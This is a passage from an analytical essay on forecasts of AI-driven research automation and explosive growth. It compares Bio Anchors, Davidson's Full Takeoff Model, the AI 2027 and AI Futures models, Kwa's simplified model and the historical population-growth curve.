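
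### How much automation is enough

Davidson and colleagues set r_S at about 1, r_H at 5 and r_A at 0.32. The hardware figure, r_H, is consistent with the history of Moore's law in the previous section. Between 1971 and 2014 the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while the number of researchers needed rose 18-fold, or just over four doublings. Each doubling of research effort therefore went with about five doublings of the technology. In the economy as a whole, a doubling of research effort gives only about a third of a doubling of technology.

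These figures and the condition determine how much automation is needed for growth to become explosive. The calculations below assume α is one-third, and small changes to it make little difference.

| Where AI does the work | Automation needed for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Software research only | Full automation only just reaches the threshold |
| Hardware research only | More than 20% |
| Other technology research only | Impossible, since full automation gives only 0.48 |
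| Production of goods and services only | Full automation only just reaches the threshold |
| Software and hardware research equally | More than about 17% |
| All four equally | More than about 13% |

Hardware research accounts for most of the difference between these rows. Automating a tenth of it contributes as much as automating half of software research. This reverses the usual emphasis on software, though better chip designs take much longer to deploy than better algorithms. The condition shows which loops are strong enough to accelerate growth, but not which will do so first.

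Davidson and colleagues calibrated the simulation to trends in AI progress. In it, AI does all of software research and 5% of the work in the other sectors. The model reaches a singularity, the point at which its equations give infinite output, within six years. The condition helps explain why so little automation outside software is enough. Software research contributes 1, which is already at the threshold, and the other sectors add about 0.32, of which 0.25 comes from hardware.

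Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that the parameter estimates are uncertain, and r_S matters most here. If r_S were 0.6 instead of 1, the total in the simulated case would fall to 0.92 and growth would not be explosive. But raising automation in the other sectors from 5% to a little over 6% would put the total back above 1. AI that can do all of software research could probably do more than 6% of other work before long, so the conclusion that growth eventually explodes depends less on the exact estimates than the date does.

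Bottlenecks are a harder problem. In the condition above, plenty of AI work on some tasks can make up for a shortage of human work on others. If AI does 95% of software research, doubling the AI workforce raises research effort by about 93%, however large that workforce already is. But if the remaining 5% consists of steps that no project can skip and that people still do at human speed, such as approving an expensive training run, even infinitely fast AI could speed up research by a factor of only 20.

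For progress to keep accelerating in that case, the share that needs people has to keep shrinking. Cutting it from 5% to 2.5% raises the limit from 20 to 40. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn their result as long as the automation of tasks advances fast enough. That is a large condition, because the question becomes how quickly AI will learn to do the last few tasks, and there is much less evidence about that than about the returns to research.

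Davidson and colleagues also caution that explosive growth can start slowly. In the formula for a single loop, if λ−β is 0.2, the wait is 4.6 years when initial growth is threefold a year and over a century when it is 5% a year. A smaller margin above the threshold also lengthens the wait. With threefold initial growth, cutting λ−β from 0.2 to 0.05 lengthens the wait from 4.6 years to 18. An economy could therefore cross the threshold without anyone noticing, and slow growth in the following years would not show that the loop was weak.

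The strength of the economic loop also depends on whether investors are willing to put a constant share of output into chips and research.

### Human population

World population is the best long-run test of a forecast of explosive growth, because the predicted date has now passed. In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population covering almost 2,000 years. The curve was close to a simple rule in which population in billions equals 179 divided by the number of years left until late 2026. Each doubling therefore took about half the remaining time, and the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026.

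That day passed with just over 8 billion people alive. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explained that the exact date was a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, and the stated margin of error was five and a half years either way. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) also reported that von Foerster did not expect an infinite population. But the fit was serious, and it predicted population well for three decades.

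| Year | Population from the 1960 curve | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1970 | 3.3 billion | 3.7 billion |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.5 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| Start of 2026 | 205 billion | Just over 8 billion |

The actual figures up to 1990 come from Kremer (1993), *Population Growth and Technological Change*. If anything, the curve was too low at first. Stuart Umpleby's list of follow-ups includes one from 1987 titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

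Kremer proposed a loop that would explain the curve. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an invention once it exists, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of people. For most of history, technology also limited how many people the land could feed. When someone invented a better plough, population rose until income per person was back at its old level. The growth rate of population was therefore proportional to the growth rate of technology, and so to population itself:

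growth rate of population = constant × population

This is the closed research loop with λ−β equal to 1 and people in place of AI researchers. The data roughly fit it. Between 1700 and 1900, population rose from 610 million to 1.6 billion, a factor of about 2.7, and its annual growth rate rose from 0.33% to 0.83%, a factor of 2.5. Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with each other, and found that those that started with more people had faster growth in both technology and population. This comparison is better evidence of a causal loop than the population curve alone, since many other things changed over the same centuries.

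Diminishing returns did not necessarily prevent an explosion in this model. In one version, each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, so a constant population produces slower and slower growth. The population growth rate still rises roughly with the two-thirds power of population, because every improvement also adds inventors. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* makes the same point about economic growth. If ideas get harder to find, steady growth requires an exponentially growing population, but growth can be faster than exponential if higher output also increases the population.

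*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) applied the idea to world economic output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Roodman included random shocks in the model, partly in the hope that they would make infinite output possible but not inevitable, but the chance that the fitted model would never reach infinity was still negligible. Starting from 2019, the median estimate for when it would do so was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

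That range accounts for randomness and for uncertainty in the fitted parameters, but not for the possibility that the equation is wrong. Growth was faster in the 19th century than the model would have predicted from earlier data, and has been slower since 1990, which suggests that the equation is wrong. The technical version, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020), notes that the infinities disappear if the model also includes the effect of growth on natural resources, and that an explosion can then turn into a collapse. Roodman takes the results as evidence that the world economy tends towards instability, which is easier to defend than any particular date.

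Falling fertility broke the population loop. As people grew richer, they had fewer children, so better technology no longer led to proportionally more people. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses this change to explain why growth in the world economy accelerated over 10,000 years while income per person in the richest countries has grown at a steady rate for the last 150. Output still pays for more capital and more research, but it no longer produces more researchers. AI could restore the loop, because a company can spend extra revenue on running more AIs.

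The change came from within the system. In a fuller version of Kremer's model, population takes time to catch up with technology, so income gradually rises. If richer people choose smaller families, population growth eventually declines. The same progress that drove the reinforcing loop thus set off a balancing one. Cohen criticizes von Foerster for not allowing for people choosing to have fewer children. The equation does leave out this kind of feedback, but Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, points out that in the paper von Foerster and his colleagues expected social, biological or ecological limits to regulate population like a thermostat.

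The break was visible in the growth rate well before it affected the total. According to Roodman, population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. The 1960 curve implied average growth of about 2.4% a year in the 1980s, but Kremer's figures give an actual rate of 1.8%. Yet the total was still above the curve in 1990, because population had grown faster than the curve in the 1960s. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the projections only began to lose accuracy around 1993. By then, the growth rate had been falling for about 25 years.

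## Adding AI research automation to a compute-based forecast

Two forecasts of human-level AI, from 2020 and 2023, estimate how much computing power it would take to train such an AI, then work out when a developer could afford it. The main difference is that only the 2023 forecast includes a research loop, in which better AI affects how fast computing power and algorithms improve.

### Bio Anchors

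*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), usually known as Bio Anchors, forecasts when someone could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. It combines a training requirement with three trends.

The training requirement is the number of computing operations it would take to train such an AI with the algorithms of 2020. Nobody could measure it, so Cotra used biology as a guide. The lowest estimate starts from the operations a human brain performs by about age 30, roughly 10^24. The highest starts from the operations performed by all animal brains over the course of evolution, roughly 10^41. Cotra gave most weight to estimates in between, which assume a model that uses about ten times as much computing power as a human brain. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky estimated that training a model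 of that size on tasks lasting days to months would cost about a million trillion dollars, far more than the world's total wealth.

Under the three trends, that cost becomes affordable. Computing power per dollar doubles every 2.5 years. Better algorithms halve the compute needed for training every two to three years. Spending on the largest training run reaches $1 billion in 2025, doubles every two years until it reaches about $200 billion, and then grows with the economy at 3% a year. If algorithms take 2.5 years per halving, the effective compute of the largest run grows about 2.5-fold a year while spending doubles every two years, and about 1.8-fold a year afterwards.

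All three trends are exogenous inputs, so even if AI could do half of all chip design by 2035, the forecast cost of computing power in 2036 would not change. Karnofsky acknowledged that pre-transformative AI might earn a lot of money or help researchers make computing power cheaper, which would make the training run for transformative AI affordable sooner than Bio Anchors projects.

### One cycle of the Full Takeoff Model

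In a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2023) made the preset trends endogenous. The resulting Full Takeoff Model tracks the share of cognitive tasks that AI could take over, weighted by their economic value in 2020. A task counts if organisations could profitably hand it to AI within a year and there are enough chips to replace everyone who does it. The model therefore measures what AI could do, which may be well ahead of what companies use it for.

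Each cycle begins with the effective compute of the largest training run, which is software efficiency times computing power per dollar times dollars spent. Effective compute determines how many tasks AI can do. In the best-guess scenario, AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks after a training run of 10^32 effective operations and all of them after one of 10^36, which is 10,000 times larger.

Automation then raises output in three areas, which *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* lists as goods and services, hardware research and software research. If AI does half the tasks in one of these areas, people can concentrate on the other half and do twice as much of it. Output at least doubles, provided the AIs keep up. A company can also run so many AIs that they do far more than their half, but the tasks that still need people limit how much this helps. In Davidson's best guess, automating a share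 x of the tasks multiplies output by something between 1/(1−x) and 1/(1−x)^3:

| Share of tasks AI does | Smallest gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |

Davidson estimated from historical data that each doubling of cumulative research spending brings about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency and about five doublings of computing power per dollar. Both figures are above 1, the threshold for explosive growth when AIs do all the research and there are no other bottlenecks.

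A simplified example shows how automation affects software progress. Suppose researchers have done 400 units of work in total and are adding 100 a year. The total is growing by 25% a year, so software efficiency grows by about 31% and doubles in a little over two years. If AI raises the yearly work to 200 units, the total grows by 50% and the doubling time falls to about 13 months. But once the total reaches 800, adding 200 units a year is only 25% growth, so progress slows to its original pace. Progress stays fast only if the yearly amount of research keeps rising, because AI takes over more tasks or because there are more AIs to do them.

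More output of goods and services also pays for more chips. If the world economy grows by 7% a year instead of 3%, spending on the largest training run grows four percentage points faster. Better software, cheaper computing power and higher spending all raise effective compute, so AI can do more tasks at the start of the next cycle.

Some inputs stay exogenous. The number of workers and the economy's general productivity follow preset paths, and so does most human investment in AI, which speeds up once investors "wake up" to AI's potential.

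### Twelve years or five

Davidson used the model mainly to estimate the length of "takeoff", the period between AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. In the best-guess scenario, takeoff lasts about 12 years with human investment alone and about 5 years with AI automation. This is the cleanest available comparison because both figures come from the same model and scenario. However, the difference includes more than the effect of the research loop, since automation also raises general output, which pays for more chips.

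A much simpler calculation gives nearly the same ratio. Let x be the share of tasks that people still do, and suppose progress runs at a speed of 1/x, where 1 is the speed without AI. Progress is then twice as fast when people do half the tasks. Takeoff begins at 20% automation, when x is 0.8, and ends when x reaches zero. This takes 0.8 units of time at a constant speed of 1, but 0.8²/2, or 0.32 units, at a speed of 1/x, which is 2.5 times shorter. Going from 20% to 50% automation takes about three-fifths of the takeoff, so a five-year takeoff would spend about three years on that stretch and two on the remaining half of the tasks.

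Davidson's report also gives takeoff lengths of 8 and 3 years, which answer different questions.

| Calculation | Includes AI automation? | Increase in effective compute needed | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy model | No | 10,000-fold | 8 years |
| Full model, human investment alone | No | 10,000-fold | 12 years |
| Full model, best guess | Yes | 10,000-fold | 5 years |
| Full model, many scenarios | Yes | About 2,000-fold (median) | 3 years (median) |

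In the toy model, effective compute at first grows about fivefold a year, because developers can use a rising share of the world's AI chips for their largest training run. When that share reaches its limit, growth falls to about 2.5-fold. Growth averages roughly threefold a year, so a 10,000-fold increase takes about eight years. The full model includes bottlenecks and complications that the toy model leaves out, such as the delay between designing a better chip and producing it. These lengthen the estimate without automation to 12 years, so comparing the toy model's 8 years with the full model's 5 would understate the effect of automation.

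The 3-year figure is the median of a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs the model many times with different values for the uncertain parameters. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises 10,000 such runs. Davidson gives two reasons why the median is shorter than the best guess. First, the simulation excludes combinations of parameters which imply that the AI of the time could already do more than 1% of the economy's tasks, which was clearly false. This removes many scenarios in which AI must improve a lot to get from 20% to 100% automation, and shortens takeoff to about 4 years. Second, the simulation allows for AI research being easier to automate than other work. AI might then already do 40% of research tasks when it can do 20% of tasks in general, which speeds up progress from the start and brings the median down to 3 years.

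A tenth of the runs give a takeoff of less than 0.8 years, and a tenth give more than 12.5. Much of the variation comes from uncertainty about how much more training compute 100% automation requires than 20% automation, for which the evidence is weak. Davidson compared GPT-2 with GPT-3, whose training run was about 300 times larger, and guessed that two more improvements of that size might be enough, which implies a factor of about 100,000. Comparisons of brain size and IQ in people suggest a factor of only about 100. If the true factor is 100, human investment alone could supply the increase in two to three years, so takeoff would be fast even without a feedback loop. Using a larger share of the world's chips for one training run would supply roughly a tenfold increase, and better software, cheaper computing power and higher spending would supply the rest.

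A longer takeoff can mean that full automation arrives sooner. If the training requirement for full automation is fixed at 10^36 operations, a wider gap between that requirement and the one for automating 20% of tasks means that AI reaches 20% after a smaller training run and starts helping with research earlier.

The model probably overstates the loop in one respect, because it assumes no delay between developing an AI and putting it to work. Partly for this reason, Davidson expected real takeoffs to take about 30% longer overall than the model predicts. But he also thought a sudden jump in capability was more likely than the model allows. After both adjustments, the median was still 3 years.

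### Why the median moved from 2053 to 2043

The Full Takeoff Model's median year for AI that could do all cognitive tasks is 2043, compared with 2053 for Bio Anchors. (A version in *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives 2045, with a median takeoff of 3.6 years.) The two models use nearly the same distribution for the training requirement, except that Davidson raised it tenfold, because doing every cognitive task is more demanding than being transformative, and lowered from 10% to 4% the chance that training needs more computing power than evolution used.

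It is tempting to credit the research loop with the whole ten years, but the newer model differs in other ways too. Davidson estimated the effect of three changes in the best-guess scenario:

| Change from Bio Anchors | Full automation arrives earlier by |
|---|---|
| AI automation speeds up research and output | About 6 years |
| Developers can use extra computing power to run AIs for longer | About 5 years |
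| Spending on the largest training run grows faster | About 2 years |

The newer model raises the limit on rapid spending growth. In Bio Anchors, the cost of the largest training run can reach about $200 billion before its growth slows to match the economy's. In the newer model, spending keeps doubling about every three years until it reaches about 1% of world output.

The second change lets developers make up for a smaller training run by giving the trained AI more time to think. For example, OpenAI found that generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and picking the best one helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. Davidson calculated that by the time anyone could train an AI able to do all cognitive tasks, there would be enough computing power to run about 10 trillion copies of it. If developers could use that computing power to get the same work out of a weaker AI, they might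 need a training run 10 to 1,000 times smaller. This would bring full automation forward even if AI contributed nothing to research.

The three effects add up to 13 years, more than the ten-year difference between 2043 and 2053. The effects come from one scenario, while those dates are medians over many, and the newer model also includes some factors that delay AI. Automation probably accounts for about half of the ten-year difference, and its six-year effect includes higher output as well as faster research.

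### Faster growth than either model assumed

Effective compute has grown much faster than either Bio Anchors or the Full Takeoff Model assumed. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) puts the growth Bio Anchors assumed at 3.6-fold a year and actual growth at 10.7-fold. *Takeoff speeds update* (Crox, 2025) puts the Full Takeoff Model's assumption at 2.5-fold a year and actual growth at about 12-fold. A 10,000-fold increase takes seven to ten years at the assumed rates but less than four at the actual rates.

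Algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of the forecast error, according to Astral Codex Ten's figures. Both models used a growth rate of about 30% a year for software efficiency, but the actual rate was about 200%. Cotra started from the 16-month doubling time in image recognition, then chose a slower rate because researchers couldn't optimise directly for a transformative AI that didn't exist yet. But progress at the frontier was faster than in image recognition, probably because researchers had already found the easy improvements in that field. Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress had received the least attention of any part of the forecast. In 2022, a reader of Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* asked about newer data that suggested a doubling time of one year.

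Leaving out the research loop explains little of this error, because AI did only a small part of AI research in those years. Crox attributed the faster software progress to faster growth in researchers and computing power, at 2.4-fold a year, and left the returns to research at 1.25. Some of that growth was probably a response to AI's success, so leaving out an investment loop probably explains part of the error.

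Crox then reran the Full Takeoff Model with two changes, first separately and then together.

| Inputs | Year of full automation |
|---|---|
| Original inputs | 2040 |
| Faster growth in effective compute | Late 2034 |
| Lower training requirement | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

Crox's scenarios ranged from 2026 to 2035, with an average of 2030. The growth figures come from Epoch AI's data, but the lower training requirement is a judgement. Crox estimated that the best AIs of late 2024, trained with around 10^27 effective operations, could do about 2.5% of AI research tasks. If going from 1% to 100% takes a millionfold increase, full automation needs about 2 × 10^32 operations, some 5,000 times fewer than Davidson's best guess. The rerun therefore replaces the training requirement that the two original models shared. The later AI Futures Model also drops the comparison with brains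 and bases its requirement on time horizons.

Sources disagree about which error mattered more. Astral Codex Ten blames the estimate of algorithmic progress and thinks the biological estimates held up well. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that the training requirement was the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Crox's results partly support the reply, since lowering the requirement moves the forecast more than speeding up growth does, though neither change alone brings it to 2030. Davidson also found in 2023 that lowering the median requirement from 10^36 to 10^31 operations moved the median arrival year from 2043 to late 2033, but the true requirement will not be known until a developer meets it.

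When effective compute grows this quickly for other reasons, the research loop has less time to speed up progress before full automation. Crox found that until about a year before full automation, AI contributed so little to research that its contribution could mostly be left out of the year-by-year scenarios. In the central scenario, people still do most of the work in 2026 and 2027, and progress barely speeds up until AI does more than 80% of AI research in 2028. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that the loop took effect earlier in at least one company.

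## How assumptions about the research loop changed the AI 2027 forecast

In Crox's rerun of the Full Takeoff Model, AI contributes little to research until about a year before full automation. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a better-known forecast, gave AI a large role much earlier. It described a fictional company whose AIs take over its coding in early 2027 and become superintelligent by the end of the year. In a later note, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that they had thought 2027 the most likely year, but that their median dates were somewhat later.

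The forecasters at the AI Futures Project have since rebuilt the model behind the scenario. Its main date first moved back by five years, and new evidence then brought their forecasts most of the way forward again. Both models include the research loop, but they give it different strengths in the period before AIs can do all the coding.

### A permanent doubling

The AI 2027 timelines model forecast the arrival of a superhuman coder. This AI would do as much coding as a leading AI company whose programmers were all as good as its best one, worked 30 times as fast and had 30 copies each. The model extended the trend in time horizons until they were long enough for a superhuman coder. It also let AI speed up the software research that helps drive the trend.

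With every parameter at its median, the model gave January 2027. Across many runs with different parameters, the median was December 2028. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, personally expected 2030, because he thought the model probably had flaws he hadn't found.

One flaw was in how the model used uplift. If AI doubled the pace of software research, the model doubled the growth rate of software efficiency (S) for as long as the uplift lasted. This assumes that improvements never get harder to find, however many the AIs have already made. The forecasters later acknowledged that they hadn't noticed they were making this assumption.

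The example below shows how much the assumption matters. Without AI, human research effort grows just fast enough for S to double every year. AI then provides a permanent uplift of 2. The last column uses the software equation from the earlier sections, with λ = 1 and β = 0.8.

| Time since the uplift began | S without AI | S if growth doubles permanently | S with diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|---|
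| 1 year | 2 | 4 | 3.1 |
| 2 years | 4 | 16 | 7.6 |
| 4 years | 16 | 256 | 35 |

With diminishing returns, by the end of the first year S is growing only 40% faster than it would have without AI, and by the end of the fourth, 6% faster. Software's lead over where it would have been without AI eventually levels off at about 15 months.

Uplift also rose early in the old model. An AI halfway to the superhuman coder, in factors of ten of effective compute, provided half of the final uplift on a logarithmic scale. For example, if today's AI speeds up research by 10% and a superhuman coder would speed it up fivefold, an AI halfway between them would more than double the pace. Under the hidden assumption, this early uplift made growth permanently faster.

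### Titotal's critique

In June 2025, a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model. He mainly objected to a different assumption, that each doubling of the time horizon might take about 10% less time than the one before. Under that assumption, the horizon would become infinite after ten times the length of the first doubling, whatever its starting value. Titotal pointed out that the starting horizon, the best-measured number in the model, therefore hardly affects the forecast.

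The table below illustrates the problem with a first doubling of 4.5 months and a target of one working month, or 167 hours.

| Starting horizon | Time to target if doubling time is constant | Time to target if each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 42 months | 28 months |
| About a second | 87 months | 39 months |
| About a millisecond | 132 months | 43 months |

Making the AI a million times worse at the start delays the accelerating forecast by only 15 months. Hardly anyone would believe that of a real AI, so the curve needs strong independent support.

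The forecasters discussed the critique with titotal privately and publicly, and accepted some errors, including one in how the code calculated uplift for AIs between the present and the superhuman coder. But they still expected the horizon trend to accelerate, because of the argument that AI will eventually have an infinite horizon. That argument doesn't imply any particular rate of acceleration. A model with a guessed rate is useful for making its builders' beliefs precise, but it gives other people little reason to adopt those beliefs.

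### Accelerating horizons are not a research loop

An accelerating horizon trend and the research loop both make the chart of time horizons curve upwards, but only the research loop makes effective compute grow faster. With an accelerating horizon trend, each doubling of the horizon requires a smaller increase in effective compute than the one before.

In the AI 2027 model, switching from faster-than-exponential to exponential growth in time horizons, while keeping the research loop, moved the forecast date at median parameter values from January 2027 to September 2028. In the model that replaced it, the same switch delayed Daniel Kokotajlo's date for the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034.

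Other benchmarks can help test whether long tasks are getting easier for AI only because of how time horizons work. If so, scores on tests that don't measure task length should keep rising at their old pace. Kokotajlo noted at the end of 2025 that those scores had sped up too, and he leaned towards attributing the speedup to heavier spending on reinforcement learning. Faster research would also raise scores across many benchmarks, so this evidence counts against the accelerating-horizon explanation but not against the research loop.

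### The AI Futures Model

The replacement, called the AI Futures Model, came out in December 2025. It follows AI research through three stages.

The first stage ends with the Automated Coder. The forecaster chooses how long a time horizon the Automated Coder needs, and the model converts that into the effective compute required. The date it arrives depends on how quickly the company adds chips and staff, and on how much AI coding speeds up research. Faster coding alone has a limited effect, because programmers who finish the code for their experiments sooner still have to wait for chips to run them.

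In the second stage, AI acquires research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. A researcher with better taste makes more progress with the same chips. The stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which matches the best human researcher's taste and can do all AI research without people. The length of the stage depends mainly on how good the AI's taste is when it masters coding and how fast that taste improves afterwards.

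The third stage runs from there to superintelligence. Here the model can produce what its builders call a taste-only singularity, in which better taste alone makes each doubling of uplift faster than the last, without more chips or better coding. Whether this happens depends on three quantities:

- how much more the best human researchers get from an experiment than typical ones do
- how quickly AI's taste improves as effective compute rises
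- how quickly new ideas get harder to find

Lifland's median parameters produce no such singularity, because each doubling takes about 1.2 times as long as the one before, compared with about 0.7 times in the model behind AI 2027. Ten doublings would therefore take about 26 times as long as the first with Lifland's parameters, but only 3.2 times as long in the AI 2027 model.

The new estimate is very uncertain. Doublings get faster in 38% of runs, and in 17% of runs they speed up at least as sharply as they did in AI 2027. The comparison also leaves out growth in computing power, which the new model includes and the old takeoff model didn't. A fast takeoff remains possible even without a taste-only singularity. With Lifland's parameters, the full model gives a 26% chance that superintelligence follows the Automated Coder within a year, and a 43% chance that it follows within three years.

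### From January 2027 to December 2031

With Lifland's median parameters, the new model put the superhuman coder in December 2031, nearly five years later than the old one. The forecasters attributed the delay to four changes:

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the superhuman coder arrives | 2 years |
| Other parameters, mostly for the time-horizon trend | 1 year |
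| Slower growth in the leading company's chips and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | 1 year |

The two-year item includes the correction for diminishing returns and lower estimates of the uplift from AIs that can't yet do all the coding. About half of the reduction in those estimates comes from fixing the coding error. The other half comes from a change of judgement, because the forecasters had previously chosen a more optimistic way to estimate the uplift for the years between present AI and the superhuman coder.

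Including experiment compute as an input also weakens the loop. The old model treated labour as the only input to software research, so an AI that did the work of many programmers could speed up research without more chips. In the new model, each extra programmer adds less than the last when the supply of chips is fixed.

About three of the five years therefore came from changes in how the model represents research. New data accounts for only about 0.6 of a year, because time horizons at an 80% success rate grew more slowly than the old median parameters had predicted. Removing the research loop altogether would have been the opposite mistake, but the old model shows that adding a loop can also move a forecast by years in the wrong direction.

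### Kwa's eight-parameter model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, so it is hard to see which of them produce a result. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa reduced it to eight parameters in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. Kwa also replaced time horizons with f, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, because the assumed acceleration of time horizons had such a large effect on the forecast.

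One equation gives the progress of software:

S′ = (L ÷ (1−f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

L is the number of human researchers, and C is computing power. As in the Full Takeoff Model, people concentrate on the tasks that AI can't do, so the labour available for each of those tasks is L ÷ (1−f). The exponents α and ζ determine how much extra labour and extra computing power help, and β again measures how quickly improvements get harder to find.

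The other equation turns effective compute, C × S, into automation:

f = 1 ÷ (1 + (E ÷ (C × S))^v)

E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v sets how quickly the automated share rises from there. The share approaches 100% but never reaches it.

Better software raises f, which frees people for the remaining tasks and speeds up software research. This closes the research loop, but the model has no feedback through investment because Kwa fixed the growth of researchers and chips in advance.

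| Input | Kwa's assumption |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | Fivefold a year |
| Share of research tasks AI could do in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| Increase in software efficiency needed to go from 50% to 73% automation | About 4.5-fold to 67-fold |
| Labour's share of the returns to research, α ÷ (α+ζ) | 12% to 35% |
| Combined returns to labour and computing power, α+ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
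| Diminishing returns, β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Human researchers | Double yearly until 2029, then grow by 10% a year |
| Computing power | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more and more slowly |

The ranges are educated guesses, drawn partly from other models. Three assumptions are deliberately conservative: software efficiency doesn't get an extra boost from accelerating time horizons, some work always needs people, and extra AI labour on one task can't make up for missing human labour on another. One simplification makes the forecast progress faster, because it lets unlimited computing power produce unlimited progress even with a fixed number of researchers.

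The median simulation passes 99% automation in about 2032. By 2035, most simulations have software at least 1,000 times as efficient as at the start and 300 to 3,000 times the research output. Yet S grows more slowly than exponentially.

The equations show why the loop never becomes explosive. Rearranging the second one gives the increase in labour per task:

1 ÷ (1−f) = 1 + (C × S ÷ E)^v

When AI does nearly all the work, the 1 hardly matters, so labour per task rises roughly in proportion to S^v. Labour enters the software equation with the exponent α, so better software adds αv to the exponent of S, while diminishing returns subtract β:

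growth rate of S ∝ L^α × C^(ζ+αv) × S^(αv−β)

The loop can be explosive only if αv is larger than β. In Kwa's ranges, αv is at most about 0.23 and β is at least 0.3, so no combination is explosive. METR acknowledges that the assumptions rule out this kind of growth unless the preset inputs grow explosively. The model is therefore not evidence against a software explosion, but it shows that AI research could change enormously without one.

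Most of the increase in research output comes from chips. Near the middle of Kwa's ranges, α is about 0.21 and ζ about 0.69. Raising automation from 37.5% to 99% gives people about 62 times as much time for each remaining task, but multiplies research output by only about 2.4. Computing power grows roughly a thousandfold between 2026 and 2035, which multiplies output by about 100. The forecast would change far more if companies stopped buying chips at that pace than if AI coding turned out somewhat less useful.

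The forecast depends most on β and v. Even with β at 0.9, the median for 99% automation is 2034, and Kwa found that it moves beyond 2036 only with both strong diminishing returns and slow automation. METR therefore expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. That conclusion is less certain than it sounds because the models rely on many of the same guesses, and Kwa had no earlier period of substantial automation on which to test this model.

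### Starting from full automation

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden's 2025 simulation for Forethought, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, starts at a point that Kwa's model never reaches. AI can already do all AI research, and the supply of chips stays fixed, so any further progress has to come from software. The simulation draws three uncertain parameters from wide ranges:

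| Parameter | Range | Middle value |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed of software progress, compared with its recent pace | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Room for improvement before software reaches its limits | 6 to 16 factors of ten | 11 factors of ten |

In the simulation, r falls as software approaches those limits. Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten.

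The initial speed matters as much as r for the smaller of these outcomes. Suppose software and chips each contributed half of recent AI progress. With a fixed stock of chips, software would have to supply both halves, so three years of overall progress would take six years' worth of software progress. At eight times the recent pace of software progress, that would take nine months, even if the pace never increased. Ten years of overall progress would take two and a half years at the same speed, so fitting it into one year would require either a much faster start or strong acceleration.

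These probabilities can't replace a forecast of when AI will automate research, because the simulation assumes that it already has. They also depend on how improvements in AI researchers are measured. Davidson and Houlden convert these improvements into an equivalent number of extra researchers working in parallel, and base r mainly on how quickly AI has become more efficient. The AI Futures Model estimates research taste directly, which better represents the value of choosing the right experiment, but there is less historical data on taste. It also allows the company to keep adding chips, so a weak software loop slows takeoff less in that model.

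### The forecasts move forward again

Early in 2026, the forecasters Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the original scenario's pace. In July, they raised the figure to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's progression from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, though they also expected slower growth in chips and staff.

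The scenario's grade depends heavily on which measures are included. Its time horizons at an 80% success rate were 111 and 114 times too long compared with the internal data from OpenAI and Google that Naam used. The scenario could therefore be roughly on schedule for benchmarks and revenue and still greatly overestimate how much real research AI can do on its own.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The main reasons were faster growth in time horizons and the ability of new coding models. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the time horizon the Automated Coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one. Neither the shorter doubling times nor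 the lower horizon requirement made the research loop stronger.

In August, the forecasters stopped relying mainly on time horizons and gave more weight to coding uplift. Their simplest version assumes that uplift minus 1, the part of the speed-up that comes from AI, doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. Kwa's equations imply the same pattern if effective compute grows steadily, since uplift minus 1 is then (C × S ÷ E)^v.

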